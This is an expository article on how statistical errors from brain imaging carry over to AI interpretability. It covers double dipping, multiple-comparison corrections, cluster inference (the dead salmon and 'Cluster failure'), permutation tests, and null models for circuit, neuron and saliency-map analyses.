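The main defence was that the selection step was itself a valid test. Nichols and Poline (2009) explain in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* that a properly corrected threshold leaves at most a 5% chance that any voxel without an effect survives. The surviving voxels are then mostly or entirely real findings, unlike those in the pure-noise simulation that Vul and colleagues used as an illustration. Nichols and Poline also object to the ceiling of 0.74 because it applies to the population correlation, and the correlation in a sample of 25 people can easily differ from that value by 0.4.

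Lieberman, Berkman and Wager, in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), likewise describe the usual analysis as a single valid step, after which researchers merely plot what they found. They accept that the plotted correlations are biased, but estimate the bias at a modest 0.12 from the difference between independent and non-independent correlations in the survey.

In their *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion"*, Vul and colleagues agree that most of the studies had used appropriate corrections and that 0.74 is not an absolute limit. However, 66 of the 78 correlations above that value came from non-independent analyses. Vul and colleagues also show that researchers had not treated the correlations as mere by-products of a test. One paper stated that a brain measure explained nearly five times as much of the variation between people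 as a questionnaire did (74% against 16%), but only the 74% figure came from a non-independent analysis.

Vul and colleagues reject the estimate of 0.12 because the bias depends on each study's sample size, threshold, noise and true effect, so it cannot be estimated from the difference between two groups of studies. They knew of only one reanalysis, in which a correlation of about 0.81 dropped to about 0.56. They describe the original figure as an overestimate by at least a factor of two, which is true of the variance explained (66% against 31%) but not of the correlation.

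In his commentary *Big Correlations in Little Studies* (2009), Yarkoni agreed that the correlations were inflated but mainly blamed small samples and strict thresholds. He argued that the inflation may be even worse than Vul and colleagues suggested. In his example, the true correlation is 0.4, and researchers test 20 people at a threshold of p < 0.005. With a two-sided test, only an observed correlation of about 0.60 or more passes. About one study in eight would detect the effect, and those that did would all overstate it by at least half.

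This explanation is compatible with double dipping. A small sample makes the estimates noisy, only the largest pass a strict threshold, and measuring them again on the same data keeps the error. An estimate from new data would still be noisy, but it would not be biased upwards.

The two sides soon agreed on most of the statistics. In *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, Lindquist and Gelman concluded that a properly corrected test remains valid, but that the reported correlation can be "radically inflated". In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (2010), five researchers, including Vul, Nichols, Kriegeskorte and Lindquist, agreed that slight distortions are common, that severe errors are less common, and that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size. They still disagreed on some questions, including whether anyone should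 publish such estimates, even with a warning.

Later work with more people supports the concern about small samples. *Neurofunctional underpinnings of individual differences in visual episodic memory performance* drew 5,000 random samples at each of several sizes from a large dataset. The correlation between brain activity and memory varied widely in small samples, sometimes changing sign, and stabilized only in samples of more than 500 people.

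### Top components and their reported effects

In attribution studies, whether double dipping biases a result depends on what the researcher claims. Exact patching has no measurement noise, so a component's average effect over 500 prompts is correct for those prompts, however the researcher chose the component. Bias arises when the researcher uses the same prompts both to choose the component and to estimate its average effect on other prompts.

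Selecting and measuring edges on the same prompts may introduce little bias if there are many independent prompts. Given the variation that Méloux and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small, an edge's average exact patching score over 500 prompts typically has a standard error of about 2% of its value. Even an average that was three standard errors too high by chance would overstate the edge's strength by only 7%. With 20 prompts, an average three standard errors too high would overstate it by 34%, and by at least twice that with the fast gradient-based approximations.

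The risk is greater for rare effects. If a network had 1,000 components like F in the earlier example, which scores 10 on 5% of inputs and 0 on the rest, about 75 of them would score 10 on three or more of 20 inputs. Their averages would be at least 1.5, three times the true value of 0.5, and a ranking by average would put these components at the top.

Claims that a circuit is specific to one task can go wrong in the same way as the jealousy study. If a researcher picks the top ten of the 10,000 noise components on addition prompts, those ten average 0.75 on the same prompts and about 0 on subtraction prompts, so they look like an addition circuit. A fair comparison needs addition prompts that weren't used to pick the components.

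Researchers can also double dip by dividing the inputs into groups. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes an experiment in which a treatment has no overall effect on a population of neurons. The researchers then split the neurons by their activity before the treatment, and find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones quieter. Noise alone would produce this pattern, because extreme measurements tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Grouping prompts by their attribution scores carries a similar risk, because the groups will differ in those scores even if the model processes all the prompts the same way. Testing whether the groups are real therefore requires new prompts.

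Choosing settings such as the layer or the threshold is also a form of selection. GPT-2 small has 12 layers. If none of them contains an effect and their scores are independent, the highest score will still average about 1.6 standard errors above zero. A researcher who tries all 12 layers can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on one set of inputs and making the published map from another.

### Describing a neuron from its strongest examples

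To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers often run a large collection of text through the model, list the passages that activate the neuron most and look for a common theme. Because they select only the passages with the strongest activations, the theme may fit only those extreme cases.

A hypothetical neuron responds to both legal and cooking text. Its activation averages 10 on legal sentences and 9 on cooking sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both, and the collection contains 1,000 sentences of each kind. About 23 legal sentences will exceed 11, and most likely no cooking sentences will. Anyone who reads the 20 sentences with the highest activations will conclude that this is a legal neuron. The same neuron will appear to be about cooking in a collection without legal text.

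Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied Google's language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They found that the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly in one dataset often suggested a simple concept, but those from another dataset suggested a different one. The same was true of directions combining many neurons. They traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. They recommended testing every description of a neuron or direction on several datasets.

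A held-out test helps only if it includes more than extreme cases. The 2023 OpenAI paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL from passages that activated them strongly. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages, some strongly activating and some random. This separates writing a description from scoring it, but the test still heavily over-represents strongly activating passages.

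Later that year, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the same descriptions more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They checked whether a neuron responds to all the text its description covers and to nothing else, and whether changing the neuron's activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal effect. An auditor should therefore draw test passages from the whole range of activations, and write passages that fit the description to see whether the neuron responds.

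### Localizers in language models

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) applied the functional localizer, which brain imaging uses to find a region separately in each person, to 18 language models. The researchers presented the models with sentences and lists of invented words, then selected the units that responded much more strongly to the sentences. Switching off these units made the models drastically worse at language tasks, while switching off randomly chosen units did not.

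The experiment avoids double dipping because the researchers selected units by one measure and tested them by another, on different material. It would have been circular to report how strongly the chosen units prefer sentences based on the same sentences used to choose them. Because a network responds identically to a repeated sentence, a second run of the localizer must use new sentences.

The choice of control also matters. The selected units may be more active in general than random ones, so removing them could do more damage even if they do not specialise in language. A comparison with equally active units that show no preference for sentences would separate the effect of specialisation from that of general activity. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues also looked for units specialised in reasoning and in social understanding, and found them in only some models, so the method is not guaranteed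 to find specialised units.

### Ways to separate selection from measurement

The simplest remedy is to select on some inputs and measure on others. *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?* used this approach in brain imaging. It searched the whole brain in one half of its data and found a negative link between social ideology and the volume of the anterior cingulate cortex. It registered this link as a prediction before analysing the other half, where the link did not reappear.

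Halving the data raises the estimate's standard error by about 40% and makes the selection less reliable. This is a serious drawback in brain imaging. Nichols argues in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* that budgets are too limited to scan one group to locate an effect and another to measure it. Interpretability researchers can usually generate another 500 prompts in minutes, so holding out data is a problem for them mainly when inputs are scarce, such as records of a rare failure.

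Cross-fitting, also known as cross-validation, makes better use of scarce data. The researcher divides the inputs into, say, five parts, selects components on four, measures the effect on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for measurement. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the selection must start over each time. Repeating the selection takes five times the computation and can produce five different circuits. The averaged result then describes how well the selection procedure works, not how well any one circuit does.

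A further option is to keep all the data and correct the estimates. Lindquist and Gelman suggest a model that pulls each estimate towards the overall average, and pulls harder the noisier the estimate is. Suppose the true effects of the components follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each average has a standard error of 0.22. The best guess for a component with an observed average of 0.75 is then

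$$0.75 \times \frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2 + 0.22^2} \approx 0.34$$

This doesn't require setting any data aside, but the result depends on the assumed distribution. If most components do nothing and a few have large effects, assuming a single bell curve shrinks the large effects too much. Lindquist and Gelman therefore propose a mixture of two distributions, one concentrated near zero and the other spread more widely.

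Selective inference corrects the test instead of the estimate. It asks how likely such a strong result would be among the cases that pass the selection when there is no effect. Suppose a component enters the analysis only if its average lies more than 3 standard errors above zero, and this one lies 3.4 above. The ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.0003. The p-value conditional on selection is

$$\frac{P(Z \geq 3.4)}{P(Z \geq 3)} = \frac{0.00034}{0.00135} \approx 0.25$$

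so the result is unremarkable for a component that passed. At 5 standard errors, the conditional p-value would be 0.0002, and the evidence would survive.

In 2009, Kriegeskorte and colleagues wrote that methods for modelling the effect of selection in this way did not yet exist for brain imaging. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) introduced one for saliency maps. It tests whether a region differs from what one would expect from noise, given that the map highlighted it. The calculation is feasible because many image networks consist of piecewise-linear operations, so one can work out which other images would have led to the same region. *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) did the same for attention maps and applied the test to brain scans.

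These tests need an explicit model of the image noise, and conditioning on the selection can leave little power to detect a real effect. A small p-value is evidence that a highlighted region of one image contains a real signal, such as a tumour. An auditor of pooled maps would ask whether the model relies on such regions across images, which these tests don't measure.

### When both halves share templates

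Held-out data don't protect against errors that both halves share. Suppose 10,000 components each have a true average score of zero over all possible prompt templates. As in the earlier example, their scores have a variance of 1 between templates and 1 within each template. A researcher writes five templates with 200 prompts each, sets aside half of each template's prompts, selects the top ten components on the remaining 500 prompts, and then measures those ten on the held-out prompts.

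| Prompts used to measure the top ten | Average score |
|---|---|
| The 500 prompts used for selection | 1.51 |
| The 500 held-out prompts from the same five templates | 1.50 |
| Prompts from new templates | 0 |

The held-out half appears to confirm the finding almost perfectly, even though there is no effect on new templates. The ten components were selected because they happened to score highly on these five templates, and the held-out prompts use the same templates. Adding more prompts from these templates would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

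The same problem arises in neuroimaging when researchers scan the same people repeatedly. *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* accepts separate scans of the same people for a claim about those people, but requires different people for a claim about the population. For prompts, this means keeping each template entirely in either the selection data or the measurement data. With only five templates, the researcher might select on three and measure on two, but the standard error of each component's measured average would then be about 0.7. Measuring on 50 new templates with 20 prompts each would reduce it to 0.14 and leave all five original templates for selection.

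## Testing thousands of locations at once

Double dipping exaggerates the effects found by a search. Searching enough locations will also turn up effects where none exist, as one group of researchers demonstrated with a dead fish.

### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a single dead salmon with fMRI for *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what each person was feeling. They then processed the scans with standard software and tested every voxel for a difference in signal between photographs and rest.

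With a threshold of p < 0.001 and a minimum of three neighbouring voxels, several voxels in the salmon's brain cavity passed, forming a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres. A smaller cluster appeared in the spinal column. When Bennett and colleagues repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at an error rate of 25% instead of the usual 5%.

They presented the study as a poster in 2009 and published it in 2010. According to Improbable Research's *fMRI Brain Research* (2020), it outraged many neuroscientists, pleased many others and won an Ig Nobel Prize in 2012. Bennett explained in Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* that he wanted the minority of researchers who reported uncorrected results to start correcting them. People still cite the study as proof that fMRI finds activity anywhere, which is a broader point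 than he set out to make.

Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, trace the misreading to the original paper's only figure, which shows the map before correction. The paper reports only in the text that the map was empty after correction. Bennett's team could no longer find the original data, so Taylor and colleagues scanned another dead salmon in front of a flashing checkerboard. They again found clusters before correction and none after.

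They recommend fading out the weaker results instead of hiding them. In the new salmon scan, the faded map shows noise everywhere, inside and outside the fish. This would warn readers even if a cluster survived correction. When a correction allows a 5% chance of any false positive, about one in twenty scans of a dead salmon will still show false activity.

### Three corrections for 50,000 tests

A whole-brain scan with voxels 3 millimetres across involves roughly 50,000 tests (Stelzer, Lohmann and colleagues, 2014, *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*). If nothing is active, about 50 voxels will still pass a threshold of p < 0.001 by chance.

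The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Each voxel must then reach p < 0.05/50,000, or one in a million. The chance of at least one false positive anywhere in the map, called the family-wise error rate, cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances:

$$P(\text{any false positive}) \le 50{,}000 \times \frac{0.05}{50{,}000} = 0.05$$

This holds no matter how the voxels are related, but when neighbouring voxels rise and fall together, the true error rate is below 5% and the threshold is stricter than necessary. In a study of 20 people, a voxel would pass only if its average effect were at least about 1.5 times the standard deviation between people.

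The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the reported results. To keep it at 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position $k$, that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{50{,}000}\times 0.05$$

It then reports the first $k$ voxels. If 500 voxels pass, the threshold is 0.0005, at which 50,000 inactive voxels would produce about 25 false positives, or 5% of the 500. If nothing is active, every reported voxel is a false positive, so the procedure has to report nothing in about 95% of maps. This is why it also removed the salmon's voxels.

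Smoothing complicates this correction because it spreads a real effect outwards with no clear edge, making it unclear which voxels should count as false. In *Topological FDR for neuroimaging*, Chumbley, Worsley and colleagues (2010) therefore control the share of reported peaks that are false, instead of the share of voxels.

Random field theory makes use of the smoothness. A smooth map of noise has far fewer separate peaks than voxels, and the theory predicts how many will exceed a given height. It divides the brain into resolution elements, or resels, which are cubes as wide as the noise is smooth. In a map with $R$ resels, the expected number of separate peaks above a high threshold $z$ is approximately

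$$R\,\frac{(4\ln 2)^{3/2}}{(2\pi)^2}\,(z^2-1)\,e^{-z^2/2}$$

ignoring the edges of the brain. Setting this to 0.05 gives the threshold. The 50,000 voxels fill 1.35 million cubic millimetres, so noise with a smoothness of 10 millimetres gives 1,350 resels and noise with a smoothness of 15 millimetres gives 400.

| Correction | Threshold (z) | Errors if the assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|
| None, p < 0.001 | 3.09 | About 50 false voxels when nothing is active |
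| False discovery rate of 5%, if 500 voxels pass | 3.29 | About 25 false voxels among the 500 |
| Random field theory, smoothness 15 mm | 4.42 | 5% chance of any false positive |
| Random field theory, smoothness 10 mm | 4.71 | 5% chance of any false positive |
| Bonferroni | 4.75 | At most 5% chance of any false positive |

Random field theory gains little over Bonferroni unless the map is very smooth. Both can miss effects that are weak at every voxel but extend over a wide area.

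### Testing clusters instead of voxels

Researchers use cluster inference to look for such effects. They first pick a cluster-defining threshold that a voxel must pass to be considered, commonly p < 0.01 (z = 2.3) or p < 0.001 (z = 3.1). Software then groups adjacent voxels that pass into clusters and counts the voxels in each. Next, it calculates the critical size, which the largest cluster in a map of pure noise would exceed only 5% of the time. Any cluster above the critical size counts as significant, so researchers run a few dozen tests instead of 50,000.

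The critical size grows quickly with smoothness. In simulations by Stelzer and colleagues, doubling the smoothness roughly quadrupled the size at which a single cluster became unusual. With a smoothness of four voxels, the critical size was about 80 voxels. Cluster inference cannot detect an effect that covers fewer voxels than the critical size, however strong the effect is.

The usual way to calculate the critical size is random field theory, which needs two more assumptions here than it does for single voxels. One is that the correlation between two voxels falls with their distance $d$ along a bell curve:

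$$\rho(d) = e^{-d^2/(2w^2)}$$

With a width $w$ of 5 millimetres, the correlation is 0.14 at 10 millimetres and 0.0003 at 20 millimetres. The other assumption is that the noise is equally smooth throughout the brain, since a single critical size applies everywhere. In areas where the noise is smoother than average, it forms larger clusters, which exceed the critical size too often.

### Three million analyses of people at rest

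Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested these methods on scans that should contain no effect, taken from 499 healthy people in Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu as they rested. For each analysis, they drew a random group, pretended that everyone in it had performed a task at certain times (such as ten seconds on, ten seconds off), and looked for brain areas that responded. They also compared pairs of random groups. Any significant result was a false positive. They ran 3 million such analyses, using the three most common software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI.

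Tests of single voxels kept the family-wise error rate at 5% or below, but cluster tests often did not. With a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01, most error rates in the paper's main comparisons were between 20% and 40%, and the highest in the whole study was 70%. With a threshold of 0.001, most were between 5% and 15%. The threshold researchers used often depended on their software, because the default was 0.01 in FSL and 0.001 in SPM.

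An earlier version of the study, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), examined the causes and found that both assumptions were wrong. The correlation between voxels followed the bell curve at short distances but was higher than predicted at long ones. This excess correlation matters most when a low cluster-defining threshold produces wide clusters. Smoothness also varied across the brain, and false clusters were most common where it was high, especially in the posterior cingulate cortex.

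Eklund and colleagues also tested a popular rule of thumb that accepts any cluster of at least 10 voxels, or 80 cubic millimetres, at p < 0.001. The salmon's cluster would have passed by volume. For all but one of the software tools, the rule produced at least one false cluster in 50% to 90% of analyses.

For comparison, they used a permutation test, which estimates the critical size by reshuffling the data instead of using a formula. In two-group comparisons, its error rate stayed close to 5% regardless of the threshold or smoothing. On data from a real word and object task, the formula gave one cluster a corrected p-value of 0.018, while the permutation test gave it 0.249.

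### Objections and replies

Fixing a bug in AFNI only reduced the error rate from 31.0% to 27.1% in one example, although news reports blamed a software bug for casting doubt on 15 years of brain research. Neuroskeptic pointed out in *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* that a 70% chance of at least one false positive doesn't mean that 70% of findings are false. For example, a map with nine real clusters and one false one contains an error, but 90% of its findings are correct.

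The developers of AFNI objected to the emphasis on 70%. Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *fMRI clustering and false-positive rates*, called the conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist" because typical error rates were much lower. Eklund and colleagues replied that the figure came from one combination of settings: the Oulu data, a single group of 40 people, light smoothing and a threshold of 0.01. They agreed that highlighting it had given too pessimistic a view.

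Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, defended random field theory. Its formula for cluster size is an approximation for high thresholds, so they were not surprised that it failed at the lenient threshold of 0.01. They also questioned whether the resting scans were a true null. Everyone was assigned the same pretend task, so if people's brain signals drifted in similar ways during the scan, the drift could match the task and produce a real group effect. In support, they noted that even the permutation test gave too many positives for single groups. When they compared two groups at a threshold of 0.001, random field theory kept the error rate acceptable.

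However, they had also used voxels of 3 millimetres, close to the original resolution, whereas Eklund and colleagues had resampled the scans to 2 millimetres, the default in SPM and FSL. In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) tested whether this matters by resampling the same 47 resting scans to several resolutions. Resampling to finer voxels adds no information, yet it systematically lowered the corrected p-values, on average to less than half their original size. A researcher could therefore make a result significant just by interpolating the images to a finer resolution.

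Other critics considered the pretend tasks unrealistic because they had only one type of event and very short rests. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) tested two new designs with two types of event and rests of 11 to 13 seconds. In one, each person had a different order and timing of events, so a shared drift could no longer match the task in everyone. The error rates did not improve, and they were slightly higher with individual timing.

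They also found why the permutation test had failed for single groups. Many scans contained artefacts in the same places, particularly around a large vein at the top of the brain. After they removed these artefacts and switched to a two-sided test, the permutation test held its 5% rate in all three datasets, though for Oulu they first had to retrain the cleaning software. The formula-based test they ran on the cleaned data still gave too many false positives. Flandin and Friston were therefore right that the resting scans were not a perfect null, but this does not explain why the formula failed.

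Lowering the corrected significance level from 5% to 1% should remove four fifths of the false positives, but with the formula-based test it removed only about 30%. In *Reevaluating "cluster failure" in fMRI*, Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada (2017) reanalysed several task datasets to find a level at which published results could be trusted. They used a permutation method that controlled the false discovery rate. Nearly all the clusters found at a threshold of 0.001 remained significant. At 0.01, only those with a corrected p-value below 0.00001 reliably did.

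The original paper had stated that its results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies", which was roughly the size of the entire literature. Eklund and colleagues withdrew this wording within weeks. In NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols estimated that about 3,500 papers had used cluster inference with a threshold of 0.01 or looser. The 2018 paper put the number at about 2,500 out of 23,000, or at least 10%. Nobody can tell which of these findings are false without reanalysing the data, but Eklund and colleagues advise most scepticism towards clusters that barely reached significance. (Papers with no correction at all are a separate and larger group.)

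### What a significant cluster means

Even a valid cluster test supports a weaker claim than the coloured map suggests. The test estimates how often noise alone would produce a cluster this large. If that would happen only rarely, the researcher may conclude that there is an effect somewhere in the cluster, but not that every voxel in it is active, or even that most are.

Suppose a significant cluster of 2,000 voxels covers both the amygdala and part of the hippocampus. A paper that reports activity in both makes two claims, but the test supports only the claim that at least one of them is active. A looser cluster-defining threshold makes this worse because it joins separate areas into larger clusters. The evidence that something is active may then become stronger while its location becomes less certain.

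Smoothing blurs the location further. Stelzer and colleagues calculate that with a smoothing width of two voxels, over 90% of the signal at a voxel comes from its neighbours. Smoothing can also merge two nearby activations into one that peaks between them, where there was no activity.

### Blobs in saliency maps

Pooled saliency maps often show smooth blobs too, and some of that smoothness comes from the method. GradCAM, which produced the averaged retinal maps described earlier, calculates its scores on the coarse grid of one of the network's last layers and then enlarges them to the size of the image. If the grid is 7 × 7 and the image is 224 × 224 pixels, the map contains 50,176 values, about as many as there are voxels in a brain scan, but they come from only 49 separate measurements.

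If all 49 values are noise, the highest will still lie about 2.2 standard errors above zero on average. Enlarging the grid turns that value into a smooth patch of about a thousand pixels, which gets the brightest colour if the software scales the colours to the map's own maximum. Noise alone can produce a patch of this size, so the size doesn't show that the result is reliable, though a reader who expects noise to look speckled may think it does.

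Testing the original grid is safer. A Bonferroni correction for its 49 cells requires p < 0.001, whereas correcting for every pixel would needlessly require a p-value below one in a million. Using the cluster formulas from brain imaging would be riskier still, because resampling alone changed their results in the study by Mueller and colleagues.

Researchers have had problems applying these formulas to a new kind of image. *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* examines a cluster test that an earlier study adapted for optical images of mouse brains. With samples of 16, the test's family-wise error rate was 92% instead of 5%. This was partly due to a programming error that applied a threshold of 0.05 to the pixels but calculated the critical cluster size for a threshold of 0.001. Testing the method on null data exposed the problem.

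### A permutation test for pooled attributions

A permutation test does not need a formula for the smoothness, so it transfers more easily. Suppose a network scores retinal photographs for glaucoma. A researcher has attribution maps of this score for 100 eyes with glaucoma and 100 healthy eyes, each from a different person and all in the same orientation, and wants to know whether the network relies on different parts of the image in the two groups.

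1. At each location, calculate $t$ for the difference between the two groups' average attributions.
2. Keep the locations that pass a cluster-defining threshold chosen in advance, join neighbours into clusters and count the locations in each.
3. Shuffle the labels "glaucoma" and "healthy" among the 200 maps, without changing the maps themselves. Repeat steps 1 and 2, but record only the size of the largest cluster.
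4. Repeat step 3 many times, for example 999.

If $M_b$ is the largest cluster in shuffle $b$, and $B$ is the number of shuffles, then a real cluster of size $s$ has the corrected p-value

$$p(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{b : M_b \ge s\}}{B + 1}$$

For example, the real data might contain a cluster of nine grid cells and another of three. If 12 of the 999 shuffles produce a largest cluster of at least nine cells, the bigger cluster has a p-value of 13/1,000, or 0.013. If 210 shuffles produce a largest cluster of at least three cells, the smaller cluster has a p-value of 0.211 and could easily be chance.

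Recording only the largest cluster corrects for searching the whole map. A map contains false positives exactly when its largest chance cluster exceeds the critical size, so if that happens in at most 5% of maps, at most 5% contain any false positives. *Evaluation of Second-Level Inference in fMRI Analysis* gives the same argument for single voxels, using the highest test value instead of the largest cluster.

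Shuffling leaves each individual map intact, so the shuffled maps are as smooth as the real ones. If enlarging the grid inflates the real clusters, it also inflates the chance clusters. Uneven smoothness does not raise the overall error rate, but false positives will tend to appear in the smoothest areas, and the test will be less sensitive elsewhere.

The shuffling has to account for any links between inputs. If the dataset contained photographs of both eyes of each person, the two photographs would need the same label in every shuffle. Prompts from the same template would also need to share a label if each template belongs to only one group. With four templates in each group, there are only 70 ways to assign the labels, however many prompts the templates produce, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/70, or about 0.014.

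Attention heads and learned features have no natural neighbours, so they don't form spatial clusters. Random field theory doesn't apply to them either, because it requires a regular grid. *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA* makes this point about measurements for whole brain regions. Researchers can still use permutation, recording the largest absolute $t$ among all components in each shuffle and comparing each component's unshuffled absolute $t$ with these maxima. If the search covers several layers or attribution methods, the maximum should be taken across all of them.

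Correction for multiple comparisons matters here as much as in brain imaging. At an uncorrected threshold of 0.001, about 32 edges in GPT-2 small and about 131 features in a dictionary of 131,000 would pass by chance. The shuffles take little compute because they reuse the existing scores instead of rerunning the network.

Taylor and colleagues think any part of the brain's grey matter is unlikely to have a response of exactly zero, and the same is probably true of the components of a trained network. As with prevalence, even tiny effects will therefore become significant with enough data. An auditor with 100,000 prompts might find that nearly every head passes the test, and would then have to judge the heads by effect size. Correction is most useful when testing many components on few inputs.

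Shuffling labels also tests only the null hypothesis that the two groups of inputs do not differ, so it cannot show whether a network with random weights would produce a similar map.

### Why flipping signs is riskier

Often there is only one group of inputs, and the question is whether a component's average score differs from zero. With no labels to shuffle, brain imaging researchers usually flip the sign of each person's whole map at random instead. If people's effects are only noise around zero, +2 was as likely as −2, so the flipped data are as plausible as the real data.

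Sign flipping requires the noise to be symmetric. In the study of resting scans, it produced error rates of up to 40%, while shuffling people between two groups worked well. The artefacts around the large vein did not average out within a single group, but they cancelled in comparisons between two groups.

We have even less reason to expect attribution scores to be symmetric. Absolute scores average above zero even when they are pure noise, and signed scores can be lopsided too, as with component F in the earlier example.

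Suppose a component scores −1 on 90% of inputs and +9 on the other 10%, so its true average is zero. A sample of 20 inputs has a 12% chance of containing no +9 scores. All 20 scores are then −1, and only two of the roughly one million possible combinations of signs give an average as far from zero. The p-value from a sign-flipping test is therefore about 0.000002, even though the true average is zero. Correcting for 10,000 components would not help, because this p-value is below even the Bonferroni threshold of 0.000005.

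Shuffling labels avoids this problem. If the component behaves the same way in two groups of inputs, both groups contain the same lopsided mixture, so the labels are interchangeable. But strictly, shuffling tests whether the two groups have the same distribution. If one group is much smaller and its scores vary more, the test can find a difference too often even when the averages are equal, so the groups should be about the same size.

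Comparing two groups of inputs also reveals only the heads whose contributions differ between them. A head that contributes equally to addition and subtraction will not appear, just as an fMRI contrast misses a region that is equally active in both conditions. Researchers therefore have to choose control inputs that lack only the feature they want to study.

Sign flipping is justified in one common design, where a researcher fills each template once with a man's name and once with a woman's, then subtracts one score from the other. If the model treats the two names alike, this design makes the differences symmetric around zero, because flipping a sign only swaps the two labels. The clean and corrupted prompts in activation patching can't be swapped this way, because a patching score always measures how far the answer moves back towards the clean one.

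### When a cut-off is only a ranking

Most circuit studies do not test components for statistical significance. A rule that selects the ten highest-scoring components always returns ten, even if all the scores are noise, so being on the list is no evidence that a component has an effect.

Zhang and Nanda's cut-off of two standard deviations from the mean effect has the same limitation. If the scores of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small were only noise and followed a bell curve, about six or seven heads would pass. The rule identifies heads that stand out from the others, but it doesn't account for how much each head's score varies between inputs.

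A faithfulness target tests the circuit as a whole, but it does not show that each component is necessary. If a circuit of 50 components reaches 85% faithfulness, some of them may have been included because their scores were slightly too high in this sample, and this is hard to detect from the overall score.

Ranking is enough when an auditor only needs to decide which components to examine first, or which to prune. To claim that a head matters more for one kind of prompt than for another, the auditor can compare its $t$ with the largest value from each shuffle. If 95% of the shuffles have a maximum below 4.2, for example, and only six of the top ten heads exceed that value, the other four are still candidates for testing on new prompts.

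## What a method reports when there is nothing to find

A pooled map can pass a permutation test even if the network has learned nothing. To check their methods, brain researchers had to find cases with no effect to detect, such as scans of a dead salmon and of people at rest. Interpretability researchers can build such cases themselves, but they must first decide what "no effect" means for a network.

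### Choosing a null

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several nulls, which remove different things and therefore answer different questions.

| Null | What it removes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between inputs and labels | Does the result depend on the labels at all? |
| Random weights throughout | Everything the network learned | Would the architecture and the inputs give this result without training? |
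| One reinitialised block | What one part of the network learned | Does the result depend on that part? |
| Rotated representation | The role of individual neurons | Is the result about these neurons or about the layer as a whole? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | What the network learned later | Did the result appear together with the ability it is supposed to explain? |

A null is useless if it leaves intact what the claim is about. Suppose a researcher rotates a layer's activations $h$ with a matrix $R$ and trains a linear probe on the result. For every probe with weights $w$ on the original activations, the weights $Rw$ give the same output on the rotated ones:

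$$(Rw)\cdot(Rh) = w\cdot h$$

The probe's accuracy therefore can't change. The claim that neuron 12 responds to dates, by contrast, should not survive the rotation.

A null can also destroy too much of the data's structure. *PhysSAE* (2026) looks for physical concepts inside networks trained to solve equations in space and time. These concepts vary smoothly, and even an untrained network computes many smooth functions of its inputs. Shuffling a concept's values across the grid makes them jagged, so every real concept scored more than five standard deviations above its shuffled version. *PhysSAE* therefore uses untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as nulls, and analyses them in the same way as the real network. A result counts only if it exceeds 95% of the null results.

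### Saliency maps of untrained networks

The best-known test of this kind is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). It replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. A separate test randomised a single layer at a time and left the others as trained. A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are randomised.

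Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map whatever happened to the weights. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by GradCAM's, also produced almost the same map. Guided backpropagation's maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training.

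Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly permuted labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Gradients and GradCAM produced substantially different maps for these networks than for networks trained on the true labels, while guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of each image.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but the ranking by signed score lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. The researchers explain that the method multiplies a gradient by the input, so the structure of the input dominates the attribution map.

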